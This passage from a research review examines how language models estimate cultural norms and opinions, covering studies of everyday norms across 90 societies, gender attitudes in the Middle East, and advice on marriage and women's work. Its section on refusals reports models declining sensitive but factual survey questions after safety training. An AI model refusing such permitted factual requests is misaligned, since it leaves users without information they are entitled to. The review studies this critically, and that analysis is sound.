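Some compression is sensible, though, when knowledge is limited, just as a forecaster with bad data does best by staying near the seasonal average. Squared error is smallest when the spread ratio equals the correlation. For a scenario with GPT-5's average correlation of 0.27, the best ratio would therefore be about 0.27, and GPT-5's average ratio is already 0.49. Stretching its estimates to match the real spread would make them look more diverse but increase their error. With those average figures, GPT-5's squared error is only about 2% smaller than if it had given every society the correct world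 average. The weak correlation is therefore a more serious failure than the compression, although the compression is easier to notice.

### Missing knowledge or poor questions

Eriksson and colleagues can't tell whether the models lack information about these norms or the prompts failed to elicit it. The estimates stayed compressed in every model when they dropped the instruction to imagine survey respondents or used a scale from 0 to 100. Prompting in local languages, tested for 16 societies, removed between 22% and 69% of the shortfall in spread but improved accuracy only modestly.

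Most of the survey's respondents were students, while the models may have been describing the general public, but this mismatch explains little of the weak correlation. Asking GPT-5 specifically about university students changed its estimates noticeably but raised their average correlation with the students' ratings only from 0.28, when the prompt said "people", to 0.30.

Reasoning may help somewhat. The two models with the highest correlations, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked through each question before answering. GPT-5.4 did not, and Claude Opus 4.6 ran with extended thinking switched off. This is weak evidence, because there were only four models and they differ in many other ways. Newer models might do better on the same test. All four tested models had successors by the time the study appeared, and Eriksson and colleagues used some of these, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, to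 help prepare the paper.

### Why models do better on kissing than on talking

The correlation varied widely between behaviours. GPT-5 reached 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for cursing, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The ranking was nearly the same for the other three models. The more often survey respondents called a behaviour vulgar, the better the models could tell strict societies from lenient ones, even after Eriksson and colleagues controlled for how much societies differed on each scenario. They first found this link in GPT-5's answers, then registered it as a prediction before testing the other three models, and it held in all three. The models had no comparable advantage on inconsiderate or senseless behaviour.

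Eriksson and colleagues' explanation is that people write more openly about cultural differences in vulgar behaviour, so the training data contain more about those differences. This is plausible, because travel guides warn visitors about kissing in public, while few writers have compared attitudes to reading newspapers on buses. They call the explanation provisional because it rests on only 15 behaviours.

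A model might instead know nothing about kissing norms and apply a single ranking of countries, from liberal to conservative, to every behaviour. That ranking would work well for kissing and flirting, where individualistic societies are more permissive, but not for talking at the cinema, where those societies tend to be stricter because talking disturbs the audience. If a model does this, its estimates for talking should put countries in roughly the same order as its estimates for kissing, a mistake the first explanation does not predict.

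Getting the order right for both would take several rankings, though perhaps not many. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2026), in *Same flavours, different taste buds*, predict norms from how much concern a behaviour raises, what kind of concern it is, and how sensitive each society is to that kind. This scheme accounts for 88% of the variation in the 150 everyday norms across 90 societies. Much of that variation is between scenarios, where prediction is easy, so the figure doesn't show that the scheme predicts differences between countries equally well. The same sensitivities also predict views on euthanasia and other contested questions. A language model with accurate information about a country's moral opinions would therefore, in principle, have much of what it needs to infer everyday norms there, such as how to behave on a bus.

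Even where the models know present norms, their knowledge doesn't extend to the past. Eriksson and colleagues also asked them to estimate what each rating would have been twenty years earlier, and compared the implied changes with those between the two surveys. Guessing that every norm had loosened would have given the right direction for 56% of scenarios. Gemini was right for 65%, and the other three models for between 46% and 52%.

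### Poorer countries

All four models were less accurate for less developed countries. Eriksson and colleagues removed any general tendency to rate a society too harshly or too leniently, then correlated each model's average error with the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. Across 85 societies, the correlations ranged from -0.52 to -0.77.

Controlling for two features of the survey ratings removed most of this gap. Less developed societies tended to have more unusual norms, and their average ratings differed less from one scenario to the next. With both features included, the link between development and error shrank from -0.75 to -0.14 for GPT-5 and from -0.77 to -0.17 for Gemini. For GPT-5.4 and Claude, the remaining link was indistinguishable from zero.

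The second feature matters because the models exaggerate the contrast between scenarios everywhere, so a society whose ratings are close together will produce larger errors even if the model has learned its norms as well as any other society's. People in such societies may draw weaker distinctions, but careless answers would also pull the averages towards the middle, and the share of participants who passed the survey's attention check varied widely between societies. The adjustment isn't decisive, because development and the spread of ratings are so closely related (a correlation of 0.71) that no calculation can fully separate their effects.

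Eriksson and colleagues also calculated how much of each society's departure from the world average a model reproduced. All four models did best on average in Asia. Gemini reproduced 44% of the departures there, compared with 33% in Africa and 29% in the West. The uncertainty is wide, but these results weaken the claim that models are most accurate about the West because they have more specific information about it. A model's low error for a Western country may be due more to that country's resemblance to the model's default answers.

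### The answers when no society is named

Eriksson and colleagues also had the models rate all 150 scenarios without naming a society, and compared these default ratings with each model's ratings for the 90 named societies. For GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, the closest match was the model's own estimate for the United States. For Claude it was Australia, with the United States a close second. The models' estimates for the United States were fairly far from those for other countries, so the match can't be explained by the United States simply being the most average country in their estimates. The result agrees with what Arif and colleagues found inside models when no country was named.

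The models' defaults matched Americans' actual survey ratings less closely. Eriksson and colleagues ranked the 90 societies by how close their ratings came to each model's default, and the United States placed between 4th and 24th, depending on the model. This is consistent with the earlier result because the models' picture of American norms is itself inaccurate. "American default" is a fair description of what the models assume, but those assumptions are not an especially good guide to the norms Americans actually hold.

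Replacing the American default with a more neutral one would remove little of the models' error here. A model's ratings for a named society differed from its own average for all societies by only about 0.2 points on average, while its estimates differed from the survey averages by 0.68 to 0.93 points.

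## Gender equality and same-sex relations in the Middle East and North Africa

In surveys, countries in the Middle East and North Africa differ widely on questions about women, though people often treat the region as uniformly conservative. In some of these countries, men and women differ even more than the countries do. A model with one set of answers for "Arab values" would misdescribe many people in the region.

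### Women at work and men at home

Arab Barometer, a research network that surveys the region, interviewed over 13,000 people in seven countries in 2023 and 2024. Roche (2024), in *Gender Attitudes and Trends in MENA*, reports how many agreed that a man should have the final say in all family decisions:

| Country | Men who agree | Women who agree | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 75% | 35% | 40 |
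| Jordan | 71% | 48% | 23 |
| Morocco | 70% | 53% | 17 |
| Tunisia | 68% | 39% | 29 |
| Mauritania | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| Palestine | 58% | 40% | 18 |
| Lebanon | 48% | 27% | 21 |

Kuwaiti men's views on the question are closer to those of Lebanese men than to those of Kuwaiti women. Describing the "average Kuwaiti" as evenly split would not reflect the views of either sex.

Kuwait also has by far the highest share of working women of the seven, with 56% of women describing themselves as employed or self-employed, compared with 25% in Lebanon and 11% in Palestine. The government uses oil revenue to fund jobs for citizens, and 87% of employed Kuwaiti women work in the public sector. Evidently, large numbers of women can have jobs even where most men still expect the final say at home.

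Support for equal opportunities at work is higher everywhere. Among men it ranges from 52% in Jordan to 77% in Tunisia and Lebanon, and among women from 71% in Palestine to 90% in Tunisia and Lebanon.

Views on women in politics don't follow neatly from views on women at work. According to Arab Barometer's *Tunisia Report*, 84% of Tunisians supported equal work opportunities in 2025, but 54% thought men generally made better political leaders. At the same time, 77% wanted seats in parliament reserved for women. Arab Barometer's *Amid Persistent Challenges, Iraqis Express Cautious Optimism in Latest Survey* reports the same combination in Iraq, where 72% preferred male leaders and 77% supported the quota. A single ranking of countries from liberal to conservative would not show these mixed views.

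Opinion can also change quickly, sometimes away from equality. The share of Tunisians who said men should have the final say rose from 43% in 2021 to 57% in 2025. Among Moroccan women, it rose from 37% to 53% in about two years. A model that learned about Tunisian opinion from articles on the 2021 survey would now be wrong about the majority view.

### Two rankings for same-sex relations

Disapproval of homosexuality is high throughout the region, but surveys disagree about where it is highest. Arab Barometer's *Lebanon Report* describes Lebanon as having the most positive views of gender equality of the countries surveyed. Yet BBC News' *The Arab world in seven charts* reports that only 6% of Lebanese called homosexuality acceptable in Arab Barometer's 2018–19 survey for the BBC. The National's *Most Arab men would accept a woman as their country's leader* gives a figure of 7% for Jordan.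 The Jerusalem Post's *‘Honor killing’ more acceptable in Arab world than homosexuality* gives much higher figures for Algeria (26%) and Morocco (21%).

Disapproval of homosexuality is less common in Lebanon than in Jordan. On the World Values Survey question about whether homosexuality is justifiable, Equaldex's *Justifiability of homosexuality* puts disapproval at 78% in Turkey, 79% in Lebanon, 90% in Iran, 94% in Tunisia and 95% in Jordan. Pew Research Center found a similar gap between Lebanon and Jordan in 2013.

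The 2018–19 figures are harder to interpret. Equaldex's *Acceptance of homosexuality (Arab countries)* notes that nobody published the exact question. The results also give only the share who said yes, so readers can't distinguish people who declined to answer from people who said no, which matters for a question this sensitive. Still, the choice of survey affects how a model's estimate for Lebanon would score. An estimate that people in Lebanon and Jordan are equally disapproving would match the BBC's figures but not those of the other two surveys.

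### What Saudi men believe about other Saudi men

All these surveys measure private attitudes, which can differ from the perceived norm. An experiment in Saudi Arabia showed that this difference affects behaviour. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30 men from the same area. The average participant knew 15 of the others in his session.

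In an anonymous survey, 87% of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then paid them for accurate guesses about how many others in their session had agreed, and about three-quarters guessed too low. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people privately hold a view but believe that most others reject it. Part of the error may be arithmetic, as with the Ipsos guesses about premarital sex, so the guesses alone don't show how much this misperception matters.

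The men's later behavior is better evidence. The researchers told a random half of them the true number for their session, then let all the men choose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching app. In the uninformed group, 23% chose the app. The correction raised this share by 9 points, all of it from men who had guessed too low. Three to five months later, the wives of informed men were more likely to have applied for a job outside the home (up 10 points from 6%) and to have had an interview (up 5 points from 1%). The study was too small to show whether more of them found work.

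A national online survey of about 1,500 young married men gave similar results: 82% supported women working outside the home, and 92% underestimated that share. To check whether respondents were just giving the respectable answer, the researchers used a list experiment, in which people report how many statements on a list they support but not which ones. Measured this way, support was 80%, almost the same as with the direct question.

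The misperception may not extend to every part of the subject. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, found largely the same underestimate, but markedly different patterns in answers about how a mother's job affects her family. The national survey dates from early 2018, before Saudi Arabia lifted its ban on women driving, so the 82% figure may be out of date.

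Asking a model what "the average Saudi" thinks about working women is therefore ambiguous, because the answer depends on whether the question is about private opinion, perceived opinion or behaviour. In 2018, private support among young married men was strong, but these men expected weaker support from their neighbours. Visible behaviour would have suggested very little support, since only 4% of the men in the national survey had a wife who was working outside the home.

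A language model learns from what people write, and people who expect disapproval tend to keep quiet, so its training text may reflect the perceived norm more than private opinion. This could affect people's decisions. A chatbot that told a Riyadh husband that most men objected to working wives would give him the opposite of the information that led men in the experiment to choose the app. A safer prompt would specify whose opinion to report, from what year, and whether the question is about what people think or what they expect others to think.

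### Scoring 26 models against the surveys

*How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 864 questions from the WVS and the Arab Opinion Index, another regional survey, covering 16 countries, including Iran and Turkey. It asked each question in three ways: without giving the model an identity, by telling it to imagine being from the country, and by asking how an average person there would respond.

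Their score measures how close a model's answer comes to the national average:

score = 1 − |model's answer − survey average| ÷ (highest option − lowest option)

One question, answered on a scale from 1 to 5, is whether it is a problem if a woman earns more than her husband. The Lebanese average was 3.1, and one model answered 3. The gap is 0.1 and the range is 4, so the score is 1 − 0.1/4 = 0.975.

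Scores on this measure sound better than they are. A model that always chose the midpoint of the scale could never score below 0.5, and on a scale from 1 to 4 it would score 0.83 wherever the national average was 2 or 3. The models averaged 0.690 on the 29 questions the researchers classed as sensitive. These questions cover topics such as homosexuality, domestic violence and women's rights, on which developers often train models to be cautious.

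The score also ignores disagreement within a country, which is a serious omission for a question that divides Kuwaiti men and women by 40 points. Asking the model about the average citizen produced slightly better scores than asking it to imagine being one, but the probabilities it assigned to the answer options matched the real spread of opinion slightly less well.

Scores on the sensitive questions also varied by country, from 0.53 for Algeria to 0.73 for Palestine. Zahraei and colleagues regard this as unequal treatment, and they may be right. But a WVS question needed data from only four of the countries to qualify, so some of the gap could come from scoring the countries on different questions.

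### Refusals and wrong answers

Zahraei and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can fail on these questions: suppression, where it refuses to answer even though its internal probabilities are reasonably close to the survey results, and representational bias, where it answers freely but misrepresents the country's views. These failures need different remedies, since more data about Algeria won't help a model that already has a good estimate but declines to give it.

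The 17 models with full post-training refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of harmless ones, such as how important family is. Averages by topic, for prompts in English that told these models to imagine being from the country, were as follows:

| Topic | Score when answered | Share refused | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence in the home | 0.84 | 27% | 3 |
| Other topics | 0.79 | 35% | 4 |
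| Tolerance of other races and ethnic groups | 0.69 | 7% | 3 |
| Tolerance of other religions | 0.67 | 21% | 6 |
| LGBTQ | 0.58 | 42% | 3 |
| Gender equality | 0.58 | 22% | 8 |
| Stigmatised groups | 0.48 | 12% | 2 |

Zahraei and colleagues present LGBTQ questions as the typical case of suppression, where models often refuse but are reasonably accurate when they answer, and gender equality as the typical case of bias, where models rarely refuse but are inaccurate. Models did refuse LGBTQ questions more often, but the table gives both topics the same score of 0.58. On a ten-point scale, that would be an average miss of 3.8 points, which is too large to call reasonably accurate. Models also declined more than a fifth of the gender-equality questions, so refusals on that topic were low only by comparison.

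The classification of individual questions supports the contrast somewhat better. Of the 29 questions, the researchers classed 11 as suppressed, 9 as biased and 9 as unproblematic. The suppressed group included two of the three LGBTQ questions and two of the eight on gender equality, while the biased group consisted mostly of gender-equality questions. But with only three LGBTQ questions, rewording one could change this pattern.

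One of the paper's examples shows that a model that refuses to answer may still be able to give a correct estimate. A version of the open model OLMo declined to rate homosexuality when told to imagine being Libyan, but answered 1, "never justifiable", when asked about the average Libyan. The national average was 1.1, so the answer was correct, though a crude stereotype of Libya would have produced it too. Refusing the first prompt is defensible because answering could mean voicing a condemnation in the first person, but refusing the second would withhold a factual survey result.

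The larger version of OLMo refused more sensitive questions after each stage of post-training. The share rose from 9.3% after training on example answers to 18.6% after training on preferences between answers, and to 35.7% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Its score on the questions it did answer rose from 0.599 to 0.670 and then stayed level, so the added caution evidently did not make its remaining answers worse. A model can also perform well without refusing often. GPT-5 had the highest score on sensitive questions (0.756, when asked about the average citizen) and refused them slightly less often than harmless ones. Several newer generations of models have appeared since this study, so the refusal rates of its older models may be a poor guide to current chatbots.

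### Estimating the answer behind a refusal

The claim that models contain information that their replies leave out depends on an estimate of what a model would have answered if it had not refused. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Even when a reply begins "I cannot", the numbers on the answer scale had some probability of coming first. Zahraei and colleagues kept only those numbers, rescaled their probabilities to add up to 100%, and calculated the average answer weighted by those probabilities.

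Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 4 and a model gives "1" a probability of 0.6%, "2" a probability of 0.3% and "3" a probability of 0.1%. After rescaling, these become 60%, 30% and 10%, and the implied answer is 1.5.

On the sensitive questions, the answers implied behind refusals scored 0.718, compared with 0.690 for the answers that models gave freely. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that safety training often blocks an accurate estimate without erasing it. But the gap is small, and neither set of answers is very accurate. On a ten-point scale, the scores correspond to missing by 2.5 and 2.8 points.

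The comparison also favours the refusals, because an implied answer can be a fraction while a written one must be a whole number. If a country's average is 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 4, a model that gives 2 and 3 equal probability gets an implied answer of 2.5 and a perfect score, while either written answer scores 0.83. A fairer test in the paper uses implied answers for both groups and compares refusals with answers to the same question. The gap is then 0.025 (p = 0.025), and the harmless questions show no significant gap.

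A gap of 0.025 may be too small to trust. When the researchers reversed the labels on the scale for one model, the score for a single question moved by 0.147 on average, so they draw no conclusions from individual questions. Averaging across the 29 questions didn't fully cancel these errors, and the average score still shifted by 0.070, more than twice the gap. Some models, including Qwen's, also write 10 as two tokens, so on a ten-point scale a high probability for "1" could reflect an answer of either 1 or 10 unless the researchers corrected for this.

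Other checks are more favourable. When models did answer, the most probable number matched the written answer 92.5% of the time, so the probabilities are clearly informative. Human annotators found that 27% of a sample of supposed refusals contained an answer, and removing likely mistakes of this kind raised the gap to 0.030. The refusals were also closer on average when the researchers compared the full spread of probabilities with the spread of survey answers. By that measure, though, the pattern held in only 11 of 17 fully trained models, and chance alone would produce at least that many about one time in six.

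Zahraei and colleagues also had three language models rate all 864 questions for sensitivity and repeated the analysis on the 222 rated highest. The gap in average scores disappeared, although the spread of probabilities underlying refusals was still somewhat closer. The researchers suggest that the effect is specific to the topics that safety training targets. They may be right, but the effect would also fade if it was partly chance in the original 29. The measure gives modest evidence that models often refuse for reasons other than ignorance, and much weaker evidence that they know the region well.

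### Arabic prompts and Arabic models

Asking the models in Arabic, Persian or Turkish instead of English lowered their scores by 0.050 on average. Liu and colleagues had found that local languages usually helped, but the eight languages they tested included none of these three. Zahraei and colleagues can't tell whether the scores fell because of poorer cultural understanding in these languages or poorer command of the languages themselves.

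The average overstates the loss for most of the countries. In Arabic, scores fell by 0.016 when models imagined being from the country and by 0.033 when they described an average citizen. The corresponding losses were 0.036 and 0.092 in Persian, and 0.054 and 0.076 in Turkish. The plain average of these six figures is 0.051, so the overall average appears to weight the three languages equally, although 14 of the 16 countries are Arabic-speaking.

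More worryingly, models distinguished less between countries when prompted in Arabic. They gave the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of questions in Arabic, compared with 46.5% in English. Some identical answers are inevitable on questions with few options, but the surveys show clear differences between countries, for instance between the Gulf states and north-west Africa. A Moroccan who asks a chatbot about Morocco in Arabic may therefore get an answer about Arabs in general.

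When the question was about an average citizen, the five models built to handle Arabic ranked between 16th and 23rd of the 26 models in closeness to the survey averages. These were ALLaM from Saudi Arabia, Fanar from Qatar, Jais from Abu Dhabi and two versions of Aya Expanse, which was built for 23 languages including Arabic. The only models below Jais were three with no post-training. Size does not explain these rankings, because the general-purpose models Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, which are about the same size as ALLaM, were among the closest, with average gaps of 24% and 23% of the scale, compared with 27% for ALLaM.

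ALLaM did have one advantage. Switching to Arabic reduced the variation between its answers for different Arab countries by 23%, compared with 52% for Llama 3.1. But it also had the largest difference in refusals of any model, declining sensitive questions 37.6 percentage points more often than harmless ones. Fanar at first seemed cautious as well, with a difference of 20.5 points, but this fell to 1.9 once the researchers reclassified long, hedged replies that did contain an answer. (One of them, Ehsaneddin Asgari, also worked on Fanar.)

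These rankings measure closeness to average opinion, but a regional developer may instead want a model to follow religious teaching or avoid offending a government, so a gap between its answers and the survey average could be intentional. Fluency in Arabic also does not give a model direct access to what Jordanians tell interviewers in private, and much of the published reporting on those interviews, including Arab Barometer's own, is available in English.

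## Advice on marriage and women's work

In Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, Turks were about twice as likely as Americans to call homosexuality morally unacceptable, but less likely to say the same of divorce (17% versus 23%). More Indians disapproved of divorce (65%) than of homosexuality (59%). So a country's views on marriage are hard to guess from its views on other moral questions.

### Divorce, arranged marriage and wives' jobs

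Disapproval of divorce ranged from 4% in Sweden to 65% in India, and Nigeria (55%) was the only other country of the 25 where a majority disapproved. Between 2013 and 2025, disapproval fell in half of the 22 countries that Pew surveyed in both years, including Kenya, where it dropped from 59% to 30%. In India it rose from 53% to 65%, largely because more women disapproved. India grew considerably richer over the same period, so rising incomes don't always bring more permissive views of divorce.

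Researchers know more about how common arranged marriage is than about what people think of it. In a 2018 survey of more than 160,000 Indian households by the Lok Foundation and Oxford University, 93% of married people described their marriage as arranged. In Japan, the share of new marriages that began with a formal introduction fell from about 70% in the late 1930s to about 5% in the early 2010s, according to the national fertility surveys. "Arranged marriage" can mean that parents choose a spouse without asking their son or daughter, or that they introduce a candidate whom their son or daughter can turn down. A chatbot can therefore advise a user to refuse a particular match without rejecting arranged marriage.

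Women's employment also varies widely. In 2000, about 16% of women in Pakistan were in the labour force, compared with about 90% in Burundi. These figures are not a reliable measure of what people think about women working, since a poor family may need two incomes whatever its members believe. In the Saudi experiment, most young husbands supported women working, although few had a wife with a job.

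The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP)'s 2023 Gender Social Norms Index measures public opinion using WVS answers. Almost nine in ten people held at least one bias against women, and about two in five thought that men make better business executives. The first figure is less alarming than it seems, because one biased answer to any of seven questions is enough for a person to be counted.

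### Plough farming and gender roles

One explanation for why these differences last so long comes from the economist Ester Boserup, who in 1970 distinguished farming by hoe or digging stick, which women often did, from farming by plough. Controlling a plough and the animals that pull it takes a lot of upper-body strength and is hard to combine with minding small children. Ploughing also reduces the need for weeding, which often fell to women. Where people ploughed, men therefore tended to work in the fields and women in and around the house. Boserup suggested that this division of labour led to a belief about where women belong, which persisted after people stopped farming.

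Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn tested the idea in *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013). They combined records of plough use from the Ethnographic Atlas, which covers more than 1,200 societies, with language maps to estimate the share of each country's present population that descends from plough users. In countries where this share was higher, fewer women were in the labour force, ran firms or sat in parliament. People there were also more likely to say in the WVS that men should have priority when jobs are scarce. These links held after the researchers controlled for income, climate and several features of the historical societies.

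Societies that already kept women at home may have been quicker to adopt the plough, which could also explain the correlation. To address this, Alesina and colleagues used differences in which crops the land could support. Wheat, barley and rye benefit much more from ploughing than sorghum and millet do, and soil and climate largely determine which of these crops will grow. Societies on land suited to wheat were therefore more likely to plough for reasons unrelated to their views of women. When the researchers used only the variation in plough use that came from these differences in land, they again found that ploughing was associated with fewer women in the labour force.

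They also studied the children of immigrants in the United States and Europe. Daughters of parents from plough-using countries were less likely to work than other immigrants' daughters, although they faced the same laws and labour market. This is the most persuasive part of the study because it suggests that families pass on the belief itself. But parents also pass on religion and attitudes to education, and statistical controls can only partly account for their influence.

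Casper Worm Hansen, Peter Jensen and Christian Skovsgaard argued in 2015 that the important factor is how long a society has farmed, rather than whether it used ploughs. The regions that took up farming earliest mostly used ploughs as well, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Morgan Kelly argued in 2019 that studies of this kind overstate the certainty of their results, because neighbouring countries share crops, religions and history and shouldn't count as independent cases. The wheat test also has a weakness, since land that suits wheat may have shaped gender roles in other ways, such as through denser settlement or stronger states.

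Even if the hypothesis is correct, it explains only an average tendency. Swedes descend from plough users, but Swedish women are among the most likely in the world to have jobs. The plough also can't explain why Kenyan opinion on divorce changed so much in twelve years.

### Ten dilemmas in ten countries

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten dilemmas. In one, a woman married six months ago is expected by her husband and both families to leave her job. In others, a family presses the user to marry someone the user feels nothing for, an eldest child has a job offer abroad while the parents need care, and an employee is sure a manager's decision is wrong.

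The models received each dilemma in English with no country mentioned, which served as the American baseline. For nine other countries, they received it in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. They gave 840 replies and never refused.

Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, scored every reply from 1 (strongly collectivist) through 3 (balanced) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata averaged the two scores and subtracted an "anchor", a WVS number meant to represent local opinion on the subject. A positive difference would mean that the advice was more individualist than opinion in the user's country.

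The gap averaged 0.76 points. It was widest on women's careers (1.85) and arranged marriage (about 1.8), and slightly negative on challenging a manager (-0.26). Nigeria had the widest gap of any country (1.85), and Japan had the only negative one (-0.43). Jeripity Venkata attributes Japan's result to an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as group-minded and deferential.

### The wrong survey questions

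All of these gaps depend on the anchors, and most of the anchors come from the wrong questions. The study gives the number of each survey item it used, and the World Values Survey's master questionnaire gives the wording:

| Item | Label in the study | What the survey asks | Dilemmas that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q71 | Authority | Confidence in the government | Parents' choice of degree; manager; doctor |
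| Q75 | Gender | Confidence in universities | Women's careers |
| Q45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good or bad | Arranged marriage; unhappy marriage |
| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives | Eldest child abroad; reporting a relative |
| Q6 | Religion | Importance of religion | Therapy; religious event or career |

Only the religion item matches its label, so eight of the ten dilemmas have an anchor on another subject. For example, the gap of 1.85 on women's careers is between advice to wives and confidence in universities.

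The anchor values suggest that Jeripity Venkata used the wrong data and didn't just mistype the numbers, which would have been harmless. The "divorce" anchor makes India (2.39) slightly more individualist than Germany (2.35), although Pew found that 65% of Indians and 5% of Germans disapprove of divorce. China gets the lowest possible score for "authority", which makes sense if the data record how much people trust their government. As a check, GPT-4o was used to match the dilemmas to the five survey variables, and its matches were mostly the same as the study's. But this check could miss the error, because GPT-4o could match an unhappy marriage to "divorce" even though Q45 isn't about divorce.

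The anchors also seem to exaggerate the differences between countries. According to the study, a value of 1 or 5 means that a country's average is at the end of the answer scale, which could happen only if everyone gave the same extreme answer. Japan has a 5 on Q45, but in the World Values Survey (2023) data for Japan, 81% of respondents called greater respect for authority a bad thing, 17% didn't mind and 2% called it good. Rescaled as the study describes, those answers give about 4.6. The anchors seem instead to measure each country against the most extreme countries in some group, even on the religion item.

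The average gap of 0.76 and the gaps for individual countries therefore have no clear meaning. This includes Japan's negative gap, which persisted when Jeripity Venkata dropped the three dilemmas on marriage and women's careers. But five of the remaining seven dilemmas still had the wrong anchor, and the other two used the religion item, on which Japan again scored 5.

A corrected study could use existing questions from the WVS, which includes questions on whether divorce is justifiable, whether men have more right than women to scarce jobs, and whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents. The WVS has no question on arranged marriage, so the dilemma on that topic would need another source.

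### The scores without the anchors

Adding the anchors back recovers the judging models' scores, which averaged about 3.8, on the individualist side of "balanced". Replies about women's careers averaged about 4.3, arranged marriage 4.2 and unhappy marriage 3.9, compared with 3.2 for the religious event and 3.1 for challenging a manager. The contrast between family life and the workplace therefore remains, but it may depend on the wording because each topic had only one dilemma.

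The wording of the dilemmas probably raises the scores. The woman whose husband wants her at home says she does not want to give up her career, so a model that simply supports the user will look individualist. A useful variant would have a wife who wants to leave her job while her husband and in-laws insist that she keep it. This would show whether models favour the user's wishes over the family's, by supporting her just as firmly, or favour women's careers, by urging her to stay employed.

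In the recovered scores, advice to Indian users averaged about 3.0, the lowest of the ten countries, while advice to Germans and Americans averaged 4.2. The study names India and Nigeria as having the widest gaps, but its own tables imply wider gaps for Russia, China and Brazil. If anything, the models adjusted their advice most for Indians. Advice to Japanese users averaged 3.7, well below the average for Germans, although Germans and Japanese are about equally accepting of divorce. The models may indeed represent Japan as more old-fashioned than it is, but confirming this would require a proper survey comparison.

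The comparison between models is also valid, because all three had the same anchors. Gemini's advice was more than 0.4 points less individualist than Claude's or GPT-5.4's, which scored nearly the same.

The reliability of these results depends on the two models that judged the replies, since no human scored any of them. The two judges' scores had a correlation of only 0.575, so each judge's scores account for about a third of the variation in the other's. The figures for each dilemma average 84 replies, so random disagreement mostly cancels out, but a single reply's score is unreliable. Averaging can't remove a bias that both judges share, and Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that the judges may lean individualist themselves.

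### How much the user's country matters

In English, adding a sentence naming the user's country lowered the average score from 4.23 to 3.71. In local languages the drop was smaller, from 3.94 to 3.74, presumably because a question in Hindi or Korean is already a clue to where the user lives. Pourdavood, by contrast, found that telling Claude Sonnet 4 the user's country had almost no effect.

One possible reason is that Jeripity Venkata told the judging models which country each user came from, while Pourdavood did not. This might have biased the judges toward finding collectivist advice in replies to Nigerians. Nigeria provides an accidental test of this, because its "local language" was English and the models therefore received the same prompt for the American baseline and for Nigerians who didn't name their country. Those replies should be almost identical, and the label alone hardly changed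 their score, which was 4.23 with an American label and 4.17 with a Nigerian one. When the prompt itself named Nigeria, the score fell to about 3.8, so the advice probably did change.

A likelier explanation is that the two studies measured different things. Pourdavood scored only the moral position that a reply implied. If a model tells an Indian wife to keep her job but win over her mother-in-law first, the implied position is still that she should keep her job, yet Jeripity Venkata's judges could score the advice as more collectivist. Pourdavood also found that Claude modestly changed its rhetorical tone for different countries, which fits this explanation.

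The prompts differed as well. All ten of Jeripity Venkata's dilemmas put the user in conflict with family, community or someone in authority, while Pourdavood's 55 topics included military coups and economic policy, where a user's family background matters less. Jeripity Venkata's "I am from Egypt" also states an identity, whereas Pourdavood's "I'm writing to you from Egypt" could come from a tourist.

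The conflict may also be smaller than it looks. The effect of naming the country in English was clearest for Gemini. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model closest to the one Pourdavood tested, the 95% confidence interval ran from a very large fall to a slight rise, so naming the country may have made no difference to Claude.

Language also had small effects. With the country named in both versions, Claude's advice was 0.14 points less individualist in the local language than in English, while Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. Neither result quite meets the stricter significance threshold usually applied when a study runs three such tests, and Google Translate produced the local versions, so the difference in direction between the two models may not be real.

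### Local custom against personal preference

Other models choose the customary option much more often. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) gave six models social situations and made them choose between following a local custom and doing what someone would rather do. In one, an American woman staying with a family in Afghanistan can cover her hair with a hijab or wear only a loose scarf around her neck when she goes out.

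Llama allowed the personal preference most often, followed by GPT-5.4-mini, while Mistral almost always chose the custom. Most models allowed the preference more often when both people in the scene preferred to ignore the custom, but Mistral still chose the custom. Models also allowed preferences based on identity, health or diet more often than those based on habit or convenience.

Changing the country shifted the models' choices by 7.8%, compared with 1% for age and 0.7% for gender. The models allowed personal preferences more readily in Western and Latin American settings than in Asian or Middle Eastern ones. This resembles the lower scores that Jeripity Venkata found for India, but here it could easily become a stereotype. When Borah and colleagues gave the same choices to people in five countries, participants agreed with each other least about their own country. A model that treats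 a custom as binding on every Indian would ignore disagreement among Indians. The models often matched the majority's choice, but the correlation between their uncertainty and the division among people was at most 0.24.

These results are compatible with the individualist advice on marriage. Most of the situations concern etiquette, often for a guest in another country, and deferring to a host about shoes or table manners is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a career. Five of the six models were also small open ones with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

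Borah and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning and found that it shifted them in different directions. Llama's answers became more accepting of personal preferences, while Mistral's favored custom more. Developers' choices evidently affect this balance, so individualist advice isn't an inevitable result of learning from English text.

### Women in to-do lists and stories

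Requests for advice make the conflict over a woman's role explicit. When a user asks only for a story or a list, models can default to traditional roles that they would question when giving advice. In *Purdah and Patriarchy*, Rinki, Raj and colleagues (2025) looked for this in ten South Asian languages. Purdah is the practice of restricting women's visibility through seclusion or clothing.

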